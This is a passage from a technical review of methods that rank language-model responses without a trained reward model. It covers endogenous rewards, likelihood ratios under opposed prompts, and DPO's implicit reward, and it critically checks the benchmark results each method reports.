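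In the proof, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per token adds up to at most $H\varepsilon$ per response, comparing two responses doubles this, and the sigmoid function shrinks any difference by a factor of at least four. With $\alpha=1$, responses of 500 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. At this length, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all possible tokens. If the model gives a single rare token half the probability it has in human writing, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1 for responses of only three tokens.

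The second theorem covers further training the model, by reinforcement learning, to maximize its own endogenous reward. It bounds how far the original and newly trained models fall short of the human writers under the true reward. The bound grows with $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and with $H\varepsilon$ for the newly trained one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors: an imitator that makes one odd choice enters an unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make another.

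With the constants from the proof and the same numbers as before, the upper bound on the shortfall is about 1,771 for the original model and 10 for the new policy. The proof limits each token's true reward to between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 500, and only the new policy's bound is informative. The theorem establishes a better guarantee for the new policy, but it doesn't show that the new policy performs better than the original model.

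The new policy follows from the telescoped total. If training maximizes $\hat r$ alone, as the theorem specifies, the best policy always writes the most likely response to each prompt. If training keeps the bonus for variety, the best policy is the original model. The predicted improvement therefore comes from concentrating on the most likely text, which does well under $r^\star$ because the theory defines the true reward as the one that makes human text likely. According to the paper, repeating the process brings no further gain.

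### The score in the experiments

The experiments use a different score from the one in the derivation. The appendix explains that early tokens influence later ones, and for this reason the researchers weight the per-token rewards toward the beginning of the response:

$$\hat r_{\text{exp}}(x,y)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(\gamma^{h-1},\beta)\,\hat r(s_h,a_h)$$

The RM-Bench test uses $\gamma=0.93$ and $\beta=0.03$. The weight halves roughly every ten tokens until it reaches the floor of 0.03 at token 50. In a response of 500 tokens, the first 49 carry about half of the total weight. For the other tests with stated settings, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and there is no floor, so the first 45 tokens carry at least 90% of the weight however long the response is. The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers chose these values or why they differ between tests. If the researchers tuned the values on labeled pairs,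 the method relies partly on labels.

With unequal weights the value terms no longer cancel. Writing $w_h$ for the weight of token $h$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_1)-\sum_{h=2}^{H}(w_{h-1}-w_h)\,V(s_h)$$

The last sum is close to a weighted average of the values along the opening of the response, so the ranking now depends on those values as well as on likelihood. But next-token prediction doesn't determine the values. Adding 5 to every logit at one position raises $V$ there by 5 without changing the probabilities or the training loss. Such shifts within a response can change which response ranks highest under the weighted sum, though they cancel out in the plain sum.

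*LC-ERD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, builds on the same derivation and claims that the recovered reward is unique. It obtains uniqueness by adding a condition that selects the reward with the smallest norm among those that fit the data. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network's logits meet that condition.

### Accuracy on RM-Bench

RM-Bench is a demanding test of this claim because it separates the content of a response from its style. Li and colleagues scored its response pairs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the results with three kinds of judgment the same model gave in words: a yes-or-no verdict on one response, a choice between two, and a grade from 1 to 10. The last column shows results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model.

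| Comparisons | Endogenous reward | Yes-or-no verdict | Choice between two | Grade from 1 to 10 | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 69.5 |
| Math | 56.7 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 29.8 | 60.6 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 89.0 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 74.7 |
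| Hard | 49.4 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 46.6 |
| Average | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 70.1 |

The 0.1-point lead over the trained reward model is far too small to mean anything, but a tie would still be impressive for a method with no reward-model training. The lead over the prompted methods is harder to interpret. A grade on a ten-point scale often produces ties, and an accuracy of 15.5% on code makes sense only if ties count as errors or the grades are systematically backwards. (The 57.7 for that method on hard comparisons is probably a misprint, since it repeats the easy figure and doesn't fit the average.)

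The average also combines very uneven results. The endogenous reward does well on chat and safety but is close to chance on math and code, where the question is usually whether an answer is correct. On the hard comparisons, in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style, it scores 49.4%. The yes-or-no verdict scores 57.8% on the same comparisons and loses only 13 points from easy to hard, whereas the endogenous reward loses 37.5. The best evidence for the method is its 74.4% on normal comparisons, because those responses match in style. Even this figure combines four domains, and the results for math and code suggest that most of the success comes from chat and safety.

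The difference between easy and hard comparisons also indicates how much the weighting matters. In the easy comparisons, the correct response is usually the longer one, and raw log-likelihood tends to be lower for longer responses. A score that followed the theory should therefore tend to do badly on easy comparisons and better on hard ones. The measured score does the opposite, so these results provide little evidence about the quantity in the theorems. The paper does not report accuracy for the unweighted sum, which would test that quantity directly.

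### The preference training behind the tested model

Li and colleagues claim to have found a reward inside "any LLM trained via standard next-token prediction", but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has had much more training than standard next-token prediction. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers first fine-tuned the instruct models on more than a million examples, keeping only responses that several automatic graders rated flawless. They then applied direct preference optimization to about 150,000 pairs, mostly to improve math, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on pairs labeled by people and automated methods. The labeling guidelines covered truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and bias.

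Any of these stages could have changed the probabilities that determine the endogenous reward. The 91.2% on safety is the most doubtful figure, because harmlessness was one of the explicit criteria for the labels. The base version of the same model is public and would have taken no more compute to test. It might well keep much of the accuracy, as the Qwen2.5 base models did on RewardBench with length-normalized likelihood, but the RM-Bench result for a base model is unknown.

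Li and colleagues recommend adding existing preference data to pretraining or instruction tuning, because a model trained on such data should become better at evaluation. This would save developers a stage of training, but they would still need labels.

### A later test with the same method

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) evaluated the endogenous reward again on a new benchmark. Li is also the first author of *Generalist Reward Models*, so the test is not an independent replication. The benchmark covers 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in clearly different styles and a separate prompt written to suit each response. In a task about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for a talk to teenagers. Each response is the right choice only for its own prompt. Leaving ties aside, a score that ignored the prompt and favored longer or more fluent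 text would therefore get exactly 50% of the comparisons right.

The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 61.3%, so it does respond to what the prompt asks for. Yes-or-no verdicts from the same model scored 66.8%, although they scored lower than the endogenous reward on RM-Bench. The best trained reward model scored 70.0%. The endogenous reward ranked the right response above all three others 37.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the verdicts and 25% for chance.

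Zhou and Li describe yet another formula for the score, a sum of discounted log-probabilities with $\gamma=0.93$ and no floor or value terms. This version is a likelihood that weights the opening tokens most heavily, and it doesn't use the Bellman step. The different formula might explain part of the reversal, but the two benchmarks also measure different things. RM-Bench mostly tests for errors and unsafe answers, while all four responses to an *RMGAP* task are supposed to be acceptable in substance.

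### Changing the reward with a prompt

If the reward comes from a language model's probabilities, an instruction placed before the question should change the reward. Li and colleagues first tested this on Multifaceted-Bench, which contains many different user preferences. The endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, against 56.9% for asking the model to choose between two responses. Its lead ranged from 0.3 to almost 7 points across the five subsets.

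A clearer result came from the Domain-Specific Preference dataset, whose four parts reflect the preferences of different fields. The model was given a system prompt for one field, and its accuracy was measured on all four parts.

| Prompt for | Academy | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
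| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

Accuracy is highest when the prompt matches the field, whether we compare fields for one prompt or prompts for one field. Accuracy on academic pairs falls from 76.9% to 30.4% when the prompt asks for entertainment, so the instruction often reverses the ranking. A fixed preference for fluent or typical text could not produce this pattern.

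The researchers take this result as evidence that the model can judge responses according to instructions. A less ambitious reading is that an academic prompt makes academic prose more likely, as it should in any competent language model. Matching a style to a description is useful when users want different styles, but it doesn't require the ability to tell which of two academic answers is better. The accuracies on the diagonal, between 63% and 77%, don't distinguish between these two abilities.

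### Training a model on its own reward

The final experiment tests the prediction that a model can improve by maximizing its own endogenous reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition math problems, using rewards from a frozen copy of the same model. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 points on Minerva. In the example they print, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model solves the problem in a few clear steps.

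The reward probably didn't teach the model to recognize correct answers. This run used $\gamma=0.95$ with no floor, so the 300th token of a solution has a weight of about two ten-millionths. The final answer usually comes at the end, where it has almost no effect on the score. The training could still have helped by making the model begin its solutions in a more typical way, since a good opening may lead to a good solution.

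Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who question the baselines behind several claims of this kind, also list gains from the same work of 16.4 points for rewarding the format of the answer and 24.6 points for rewarding wrong answers. The endogenous reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.4 points, from 63.0%. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but if random rewards can improve this model, an improvement doesn't show that a reward contains information about response quality.

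The choice of prompt alone can have a large effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a spurious prompt improved the model's MATH-500 performance by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Li and colleagues tested both of their models with Qwen's official chat template, so part of their gain may come from the model answering more reliably in that format.

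Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely, but clips large updates. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. If so, training on random rewards could resemble training on the endogenous reward, which explicitly favors likely text.

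Contamination is another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to matter and have found gains in models outside the Qwen family, so the review leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the input also matters. With random tokens in place of the math questions, the outcome of random-reward training depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens.

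None of these explanations rules out a contribution from the endogenous reward. Isolating that contribution would require running the same training with random rewards as a control, preferably on a model from another family and on problems published after that model was trained. Li and colleagues call their experiments initial and promise more in future versions, but the paper's public listing still shows only the June 2025 version. They also warn that a model trained on its own judgments may amplify its biases by rewarding false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned.

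## Comparing one model's likelihoods under two prompts

The endogenous-reward experiment with four fields showed that a prompt can change which response a language model assigns a higher likelihood. Researchers have used this effect to score responses by measuring each one's log-probability under two prompts, for example a description of a good assistant and a description of a bad one, and subtracting one from the other. An unusual word lowers a response's likelihood under both descriptions, so the subtraction removes most of the word's effect.

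### What the ratio measures

Let $c_+$ be the description of the good assistant and $c_-$ the description of the bad one. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$s(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid c_+,x)-\log\pi(y\mid c_-,x)$$

Suppose that one of the two assistants wrote response $y$ to question $x$, and treat $\pi(y\mid c_+,x)$ as the probability that the good one would write it. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the good assistant was the writer:

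$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x,y)}=s(x,y)+\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}$$

The last term depends only on the question. So of two responses to the same question, the one with the higher score is more likely to have come from the good assistant, according to the model's probabilities.

The following example uses invented log-probabilities for two answers to the question "When did the First World War begin?" One prompt describes an assistant that checks its facts, and the other describes a careless assistant. The plain likelihood treats the two assistants as equally common. Both answers have the same number of tokens, so normalizing by length would change nothing.

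| Answer | Plain | Careful assistant | Careless assistant | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The war commenced in 1914." | −9.1 | −8.8 | −9.6 | +0.8 |
| "The war started in 1915." | −6.9 | −7.9 | −6.4 | −1.5 |

Plain likelihood is higher for the wrong answer by 2.2 because the correct answer uses "commenced", which is much rarer than "started". The rare word lowers the correct answer's likelihood by about the same amount under either description, so its effect cancels in the ratio, which is higher for the correct answer by 2.3. With even prior odds, there is a 69% chance that the careful assistant wrote the correct answer and an 18% chance that it wrote the wrong one.

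The method relies on a weak assumption, that the model's probabilities after a description match those of an assistant who really fits it. If the model has learned that careful writers prefer formal words, "commenced" counts as evidence of care, so style affects the score again. The score doesn't inherently favor short responses, but length still has some effect because a sum over more tokens can reach larger positive or negative values.

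### Dividing by the probability without the question

An earlier variant uses no description of quality and compares the likelihood of an answer with and without the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, developed it for multiple-choice tests, where a model has to spread its probability over every possible wording of an answer. If the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which leaves little for the listed option "whirlpool bath". Their score divides out how likely the wording is in general:

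$$s_{\text{PMI}}(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral string such as "the answer is:". The string provides some context because the models' estimates without any varied wildly.

They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, without fine-tuning, on 16 sets of questions. The table shows the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on five of them.

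| Test | Raw likelihood | Length-normalized | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

PMI was the best method, or tied for best, on 62.5% of the sets for this model and on a larger share for every smaller one. Holtzman and colleagues offer explanations for its two clear losses in the table. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are often on topic but strange in themselves, so dividing by the ending's own probability discards the useful evidence. The correct answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, which score well on plain likelihood.

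To test whether competition between wordings explained the gains, the researchers reversed COPA so that the options came first and the model scored the same final sentence after each. Because the scored text was the same for every option, all the scoring methods gave identical results. The reversal raised the accuracy of raw likelihood for some of the smaller models but lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. The researchers suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural. The experiment only partly supports their explanation.

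Dividing by the answer's general probability is a reasonable way to remove typicality, but it doesn't make the score a measure of quality. By Bayes' rule, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi(y)=\pi(x\mid y)/\pi(x)$, so for a fixed question the score ranks answers by how probable they make the question. A response that restates the question would make it very probable without answering it, and a wrong answer that mentions all the right subjects could score nearly as high as a correct one.

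### Helpful, honest and harmless comparisons

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of score to judgments much closer to preference labels. They wrote about 200 comparisons, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. They tested Anthropic base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and no preference training. In some tests, they put a prompt before the question, made up of about 4,600 words and containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

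They scored each response $a$ to a question $q$ by $\log[P(a\mid q)/P(a)]$. This score doesn't compare good and bad descriptions, because the prompt shows a good assistant and no bad assistant is used in the calculation. They preferred it to the average token probability because the responses differed greatly in length, and they report that the choice significantly affected performance.

Larger models chose the better response somewhat more often even without the prompt. The prompt raised accuracy and made it increase faster with model size. Accuracy on harmlessness improved too, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant resisting a harmful request. The individual points on Askell and colleagues' curves are uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points for all 200 comparisons and 19 for the 50 in one category.

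The comparisons also test values and knowledge together. The researchers did not try to separate the two, and they think the honesty questions depend most on a model's capabilities. The models did best on these questions even though they made things up in conversation. A larger model may have chosen the honest response because it knew the correct answer. That knowledge is useful in a judge, but it is little evidence that the model distinguishes honesty from dishonesty in general.

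### Labels from the prompt that produced the response

Opposing prompts can also produce preference data without any scoring. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer each request twice, once after a phrase asking for, say, a harmless response and once after a phrase asking for a harmful one. They labeled the first response as preferred whatever it contained, trained a preference model on these pairs, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The pairs came from the 7- and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, used without demonstrations or preference labels.

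The method still has a close mathematical connection with the ratio. Suppose someone mixes up a pair of responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, that came from a single pair of prompts. The probability that $y_1$ came from the positive prompt is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid c_+,x)\,\pi(y_2\mid c_-,x)}{\pi(y_1\mid c_+,x)\,\pi(y_2\mid c_-,x)+\pi(y_2\mid c_+,x)\,\pi(y_1\mid c_-,x)}=\sigma\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the ratio score as the reward. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a preference model trained on these labels would learn the ratio score, up to a constant for each question. The preference model's accuracy on human labels is therefore an indirect estimate of how well a base model's ratio score would rank the same pairs.

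Yang and colleagues measured this accuracy on 2,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. The main competing method was RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which gets its labels by prompting a model to judge which response is better.

| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLCD, LLaMA 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| Prompted judgment, LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
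| RLCD, LLaMA 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| Prompted judgment, LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |

The margin of error is about 3 points, so RLCD with the 7B model is indistinguishable from guessing on harmlessness. The helpfulness results are much better. They are at least 12 points above the 52% that length-normalized likelihood from Llama 2 7B achieved on HH-RLHF, although the models and samples differ. This gap is some of the best evidence that comparing a base model's likelihoods under opposed prompts ranks responses more accurately than plain likelihood does.

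The finished assistants show a similar dependence on model size. When the 7B model supplied the training pairs, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD assistant to the RLAIF one in about 85% of comparisons on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With pairs from the 30B model, it did so in 60.3% of comparisons on harmlessness and 47.8% on helpfulness. The researchers also trained an assistant on the RLCD responses relabeled by prompted judgment. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained with the original labels to this one 86% of the time at 7B and 54.6% at 30B. The small model was more reliable at writing a better and a worse answer on request than at judging which of two answers was better.

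### Scoring responses with opposed prompts

A positive prompt sometimes produces the worse of two responses, and RLCD cannot detect this. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adds a check by calculating the ratio directly. Its method, DLMA, generates a pair of responses with RLCD's prompts and scores the pair as $s(x,a_1)-s(x,a_2)$, where $a_1$ came from the positive prompt. DLMA then trains the model on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimization that requires a wider margin when the score is higher.

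The score is the sum of contributions from every token. In one example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is". The next word "not" is more likely under a prompt about following ethical guidelines, and "good" is more likely under one that permits any content, so "not" improves the reply's score and "good" worsens it. A word that is equally likely under both prompts contributes nothing.

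The researchers first tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on the Alpaca demonstrations, without any preference labels. The table compares how well the ratio and prompted judgment agree with human labels on two kinds of pairs. The existing pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human comparisons on safety.

| Model and method | Pairs the model wrote | Existing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ratio | 79.4% | 51.0% |
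| Llama 2 13B, ratio | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted judgment | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted judgment | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted judgment | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, prompted judgment | 87.4% | 85.2% |

On responses the model wrote itself, the likelihood ratio from a 7B model beats prompted judgment from a model ten times its size. On existing responses, its accuracy is close to chance, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the ratio works only on a model's own text. They argue that a model's own responses are similar except in the attribute the prompts control, while responses from elsewhere differ in many other ways. RLCD's near-chance accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs fits this account, but its helpfulness results suggest that the ratio can sometimes work on other text.

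Part of the success could come from the way the pairs were made. If the positive prompt usually produces the better response, a score can do well just by reflecting which prompt each response came from. In a control where both responses came from the same prompt, GPT-4's preferences still followed the score, which suggests that the ratio varies with quality as well as origin. However, the comparison leaves out plain likelihood, so it doesn't show how much of the 79% depends on using two prompts.

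The size of the score is also a poor guide to confidence that one response is better, because a model can be almost certain which prompt produced a response even when that response is no better than the alternative. Taken literally, a score of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the first response came from the positive prompt. But when the score was between 0 and 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF questions, GPT-4 judged the first response better only 35% of the time, with ties possible. When the score was above 30, GPT-4 judged it better 80% of the time.

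The method produced good training data for its time. In safety comparisons judged by GPT-4, the 7B DLMA assistant beat an RLCD one 43% of the time and lost 25%, with the rest tied. Against a model trained on human labels with direct preference optimization, DLMA won 45% and lost 34%. Removing the ratio score from DLMA's training made the model worse, but it still tied with the full version in over half of comparisons, so much of the benefit came from the opposed prompts.

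### Newer models and the same ratio

Work from 2026 uses similar ratios mainly to train models, with contexts more informative than a general description. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model answers a question, receives feedback, and then recalculates the probability of every token in its answer with the feedback in its prompt. Tokens that become less likely get a negative training signal. One example uses Qwen3-8B, a released model with extensive training after pretraining, so its exposure to labels is very different from LLaMA's. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) emphasizes that the "teacher" and "student" differ only in the added context, so the quality of the signal depends on that context.

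Such a ratio equals a reward only under a strong assumption, which *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) states explicitly. The model with the extra context, $\pi_c$, must be the best possible policy for some reward $R$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi$. In that case $\pi_c(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, and rearranging gives

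$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a question. Nothing in pretraining guarantees that adding text to a prompt changes the probabilities in this way. Even a context that improves the model's average answer isn't enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) constructs a case with three possible actions in which the teacher earns more reward than the student, but moving the student toward the teacher makes a low-reward action more likely. The same can happen in ranking, where a prompt may improve a model's answers overall and still give a bad response a high ratio.

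*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses mutual information, but in addition to labeled data. It calculates the mutual information for both responses in a preference pair and uses the difference to adjust the training on that pair. Because the method requires labels showing which response people chose, it doesn't test how well a model could rank responses without them. Measuring ratio scores from recent base models on RM-Bench's style-matched pairs would test this more directly than any of these training results.

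### Prompt wording and hidden supervision

The wording of a prompt can affect results much more than the choice of score. Holtzman and colleagues tested 15 prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The largest GPT-3 averaged 74.8% accuracy with PMI and 72.5% with raw likelihood, but the standard deviation across prompts was 14 to 16 points for both.

Any unintended difference between the two descriptions also affects the ratio, so Yang and colleagues recommend prompts that differ in as few words as possible, such as "harmless" and "harmful". Liu and colleagues also tried a less closely matched pair, in which the positive prompt lists ten principles of safe behavior and the negative one is a request for helpful, detailed answers. This pair worked about as well in their experiments, but subtracting the likelihood under a request for detail could penalize a good detailed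 answer.

The descriptions may also have little effect on a base model. The two likelihoods are then nearly equal, and small accidental differences decide the ranking. Askell and colleagues found that their long prompt made small models worse at writing code, presumably by confusing them, while their 13B and 52B models improved. Low accuracy may therefore mean only that a model doesn't connect the words in the prompt with a distinction it can otherwise make.

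A person still has to write the description of "good". Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, and two Anthropic researchers wrote the 14 conversations. This takes far less work than labeling tens of thousands of comparisons. A model can't learn which responses are harmless from a word like "harmless" alone, so when the method works, the model must already represent something close to the distinction. But the description specifies which distinction matters, which is part of what preference labels do. A researcher who tries several descriptions and keeps the one whose rankings best match a labeled test set is also using those labels.

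## Comparing two models' likelihoods, and the implicit reward of direct preference optimization

A likelihood ratio can also compare two models given the same prompt. One is usually a further-trained version of the other, so the ratio shows which responses the extra training made more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this comparison. Its derivation uses two models to define the reward, so a pretrained model doesn't have such a reward on its own, as the paper's phrase "secretly a reward model" could suggest.

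### From a penalized reward to a log-ratio

When developers train an assistant by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts. For one prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

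The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to its reference.

The solution reweights the reference model's probabilities according to the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

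$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Chen and colleagues use the same relation in the form solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every response to a prompt has the same $Z(x)$, so the last term cancels when two responses are compared. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss where a reward model would put its scalar score:

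$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. Developers can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but they still need the preference labels.

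### No reward before training

DPO training starts with $\pi_\theta$ as a copy of the reference model. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every response, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair is a tie. Accuracy is 50% if a tie counts as half a success, and 0% if the chosen response has to score strictly higher. The loss on every pair starts at $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

An untrained language model therefore has no DPO reward until someone chooses a second model for the comparison, and that choice can change which response scores higher. Omitting the denominator leaves the raw log-likelihood, which favors short responses. If the denominator is instead a model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, the score rises by $\log 50{,}000\approx 10.8$ for every token in the response. In the bread example, the eight-token answer then beats "It just does." by about 40, although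 its raw log-likelihood is lower.

The algebra also works for any two models that give every response some probability. After any kind of training, the model $\pi$ is the optimal policy for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, even if the training made it worse. Whether that reward matches human preferences depends on the training that separates the two models.

### Demonstrations, mixed training and preference labels

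Training a base model on demonstrations requires no preference labels. The ratio of the trained model's likelihood to the base model's is high for responses that resemble the demonstrations more than they resemble ordinary web text. This score still relies on human supervision, because people wrote or selected the demonstrations as good answers.

The evidence for this case is indirect. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, ranked RewardBench pairs by the log-ratio of two models from the same family, using 221 combinations of Llama and Mistral models. Some of the models came from several rounds of DPO, in which each round used the previous round's model as its reference. In theory, that reference is the correct denominator. In practice, the base model consistently gave higher accuracy. For a model after its first round of DPO, the two choices differ as follows, with SFT (supervised fine-tuning)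 standing for training on demonstrations:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

The last term involves no preference labels, and adding it appears to improve the ranking, which suggests that demonstrations alone shift probability toward the responses people label as better. The improvement doesn't show how accurate the demonstration-only ratio would be by itself. Testing this directly would take only two public models, such as the demonstration-tuned Tülu 3 8B and the Llama 3.1 base model it started from, and a set of style-matched pairs like those in RM-Bench.

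A comparison between a released instruct model and its base model is harder to interpret, because the instruct model has often had both kinds of training. Li's measurements on Qwen2.5 provide some evidence about this ratio, although Li scored each model separately. For any pair of responses, the instruct model's margin minus the base model's margin equals the chosen response's length-normalized log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The instruct model had a higher average margin at every size, so the ratio favored the chosen response on average. A few pairs with very large differences could raise this average, so we can't infer an accuracy from it. Qwen's developers had also used large numbers of preference labels, which may explain the whole effect.

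Xu and colleagues found that Meta's official instruct model was an exception among the Llama models. It did very well on ArenaHard, a test of chatbots on difficult user requests, but when used in the likelihood ratio, it ranked responses less well than that score would predict. They think the score came more from intensive training on demonstrations than from closer alignment with human preferences. If they are right, a model can become a better assistant without a matching improvement in how well its ratio to the base model ranks responses.

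The implicit reward compares a DPO model with its reference, so it depends on the preference labels used in DPO training, but its accuracy can still be low. On RMGAP, where each of four responses suits a different prompt, Zhou and Li measured 55.4% for the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. A scalar reward model with the same backbone scored 62.7%, and the endogenous reward scored 61.3%, though with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The implicit reward ranked the right response above all three others 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the scalar model and 25% for chance. DPO training may have added mostly a general preference for certain kinds of response, which doesn't help on RMGAP.

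### A reward from a stronger and a weaker model

The highest accuracy for a model pair in *Dr. SoW* is 82.6% on RewardBench, obtained by dividing a response's likelihood under a DPO-trained Mistral 7B model by its likelihood under an instruction-tuned one. This figure also depends on written criteria and worked examples that the researchers added for safety, for code and math, and for difficult chat, after another language model sorted the questions by subject. These subjects closely match three of RewardBench's four sections, so the method may do less well on other kinds of questions.

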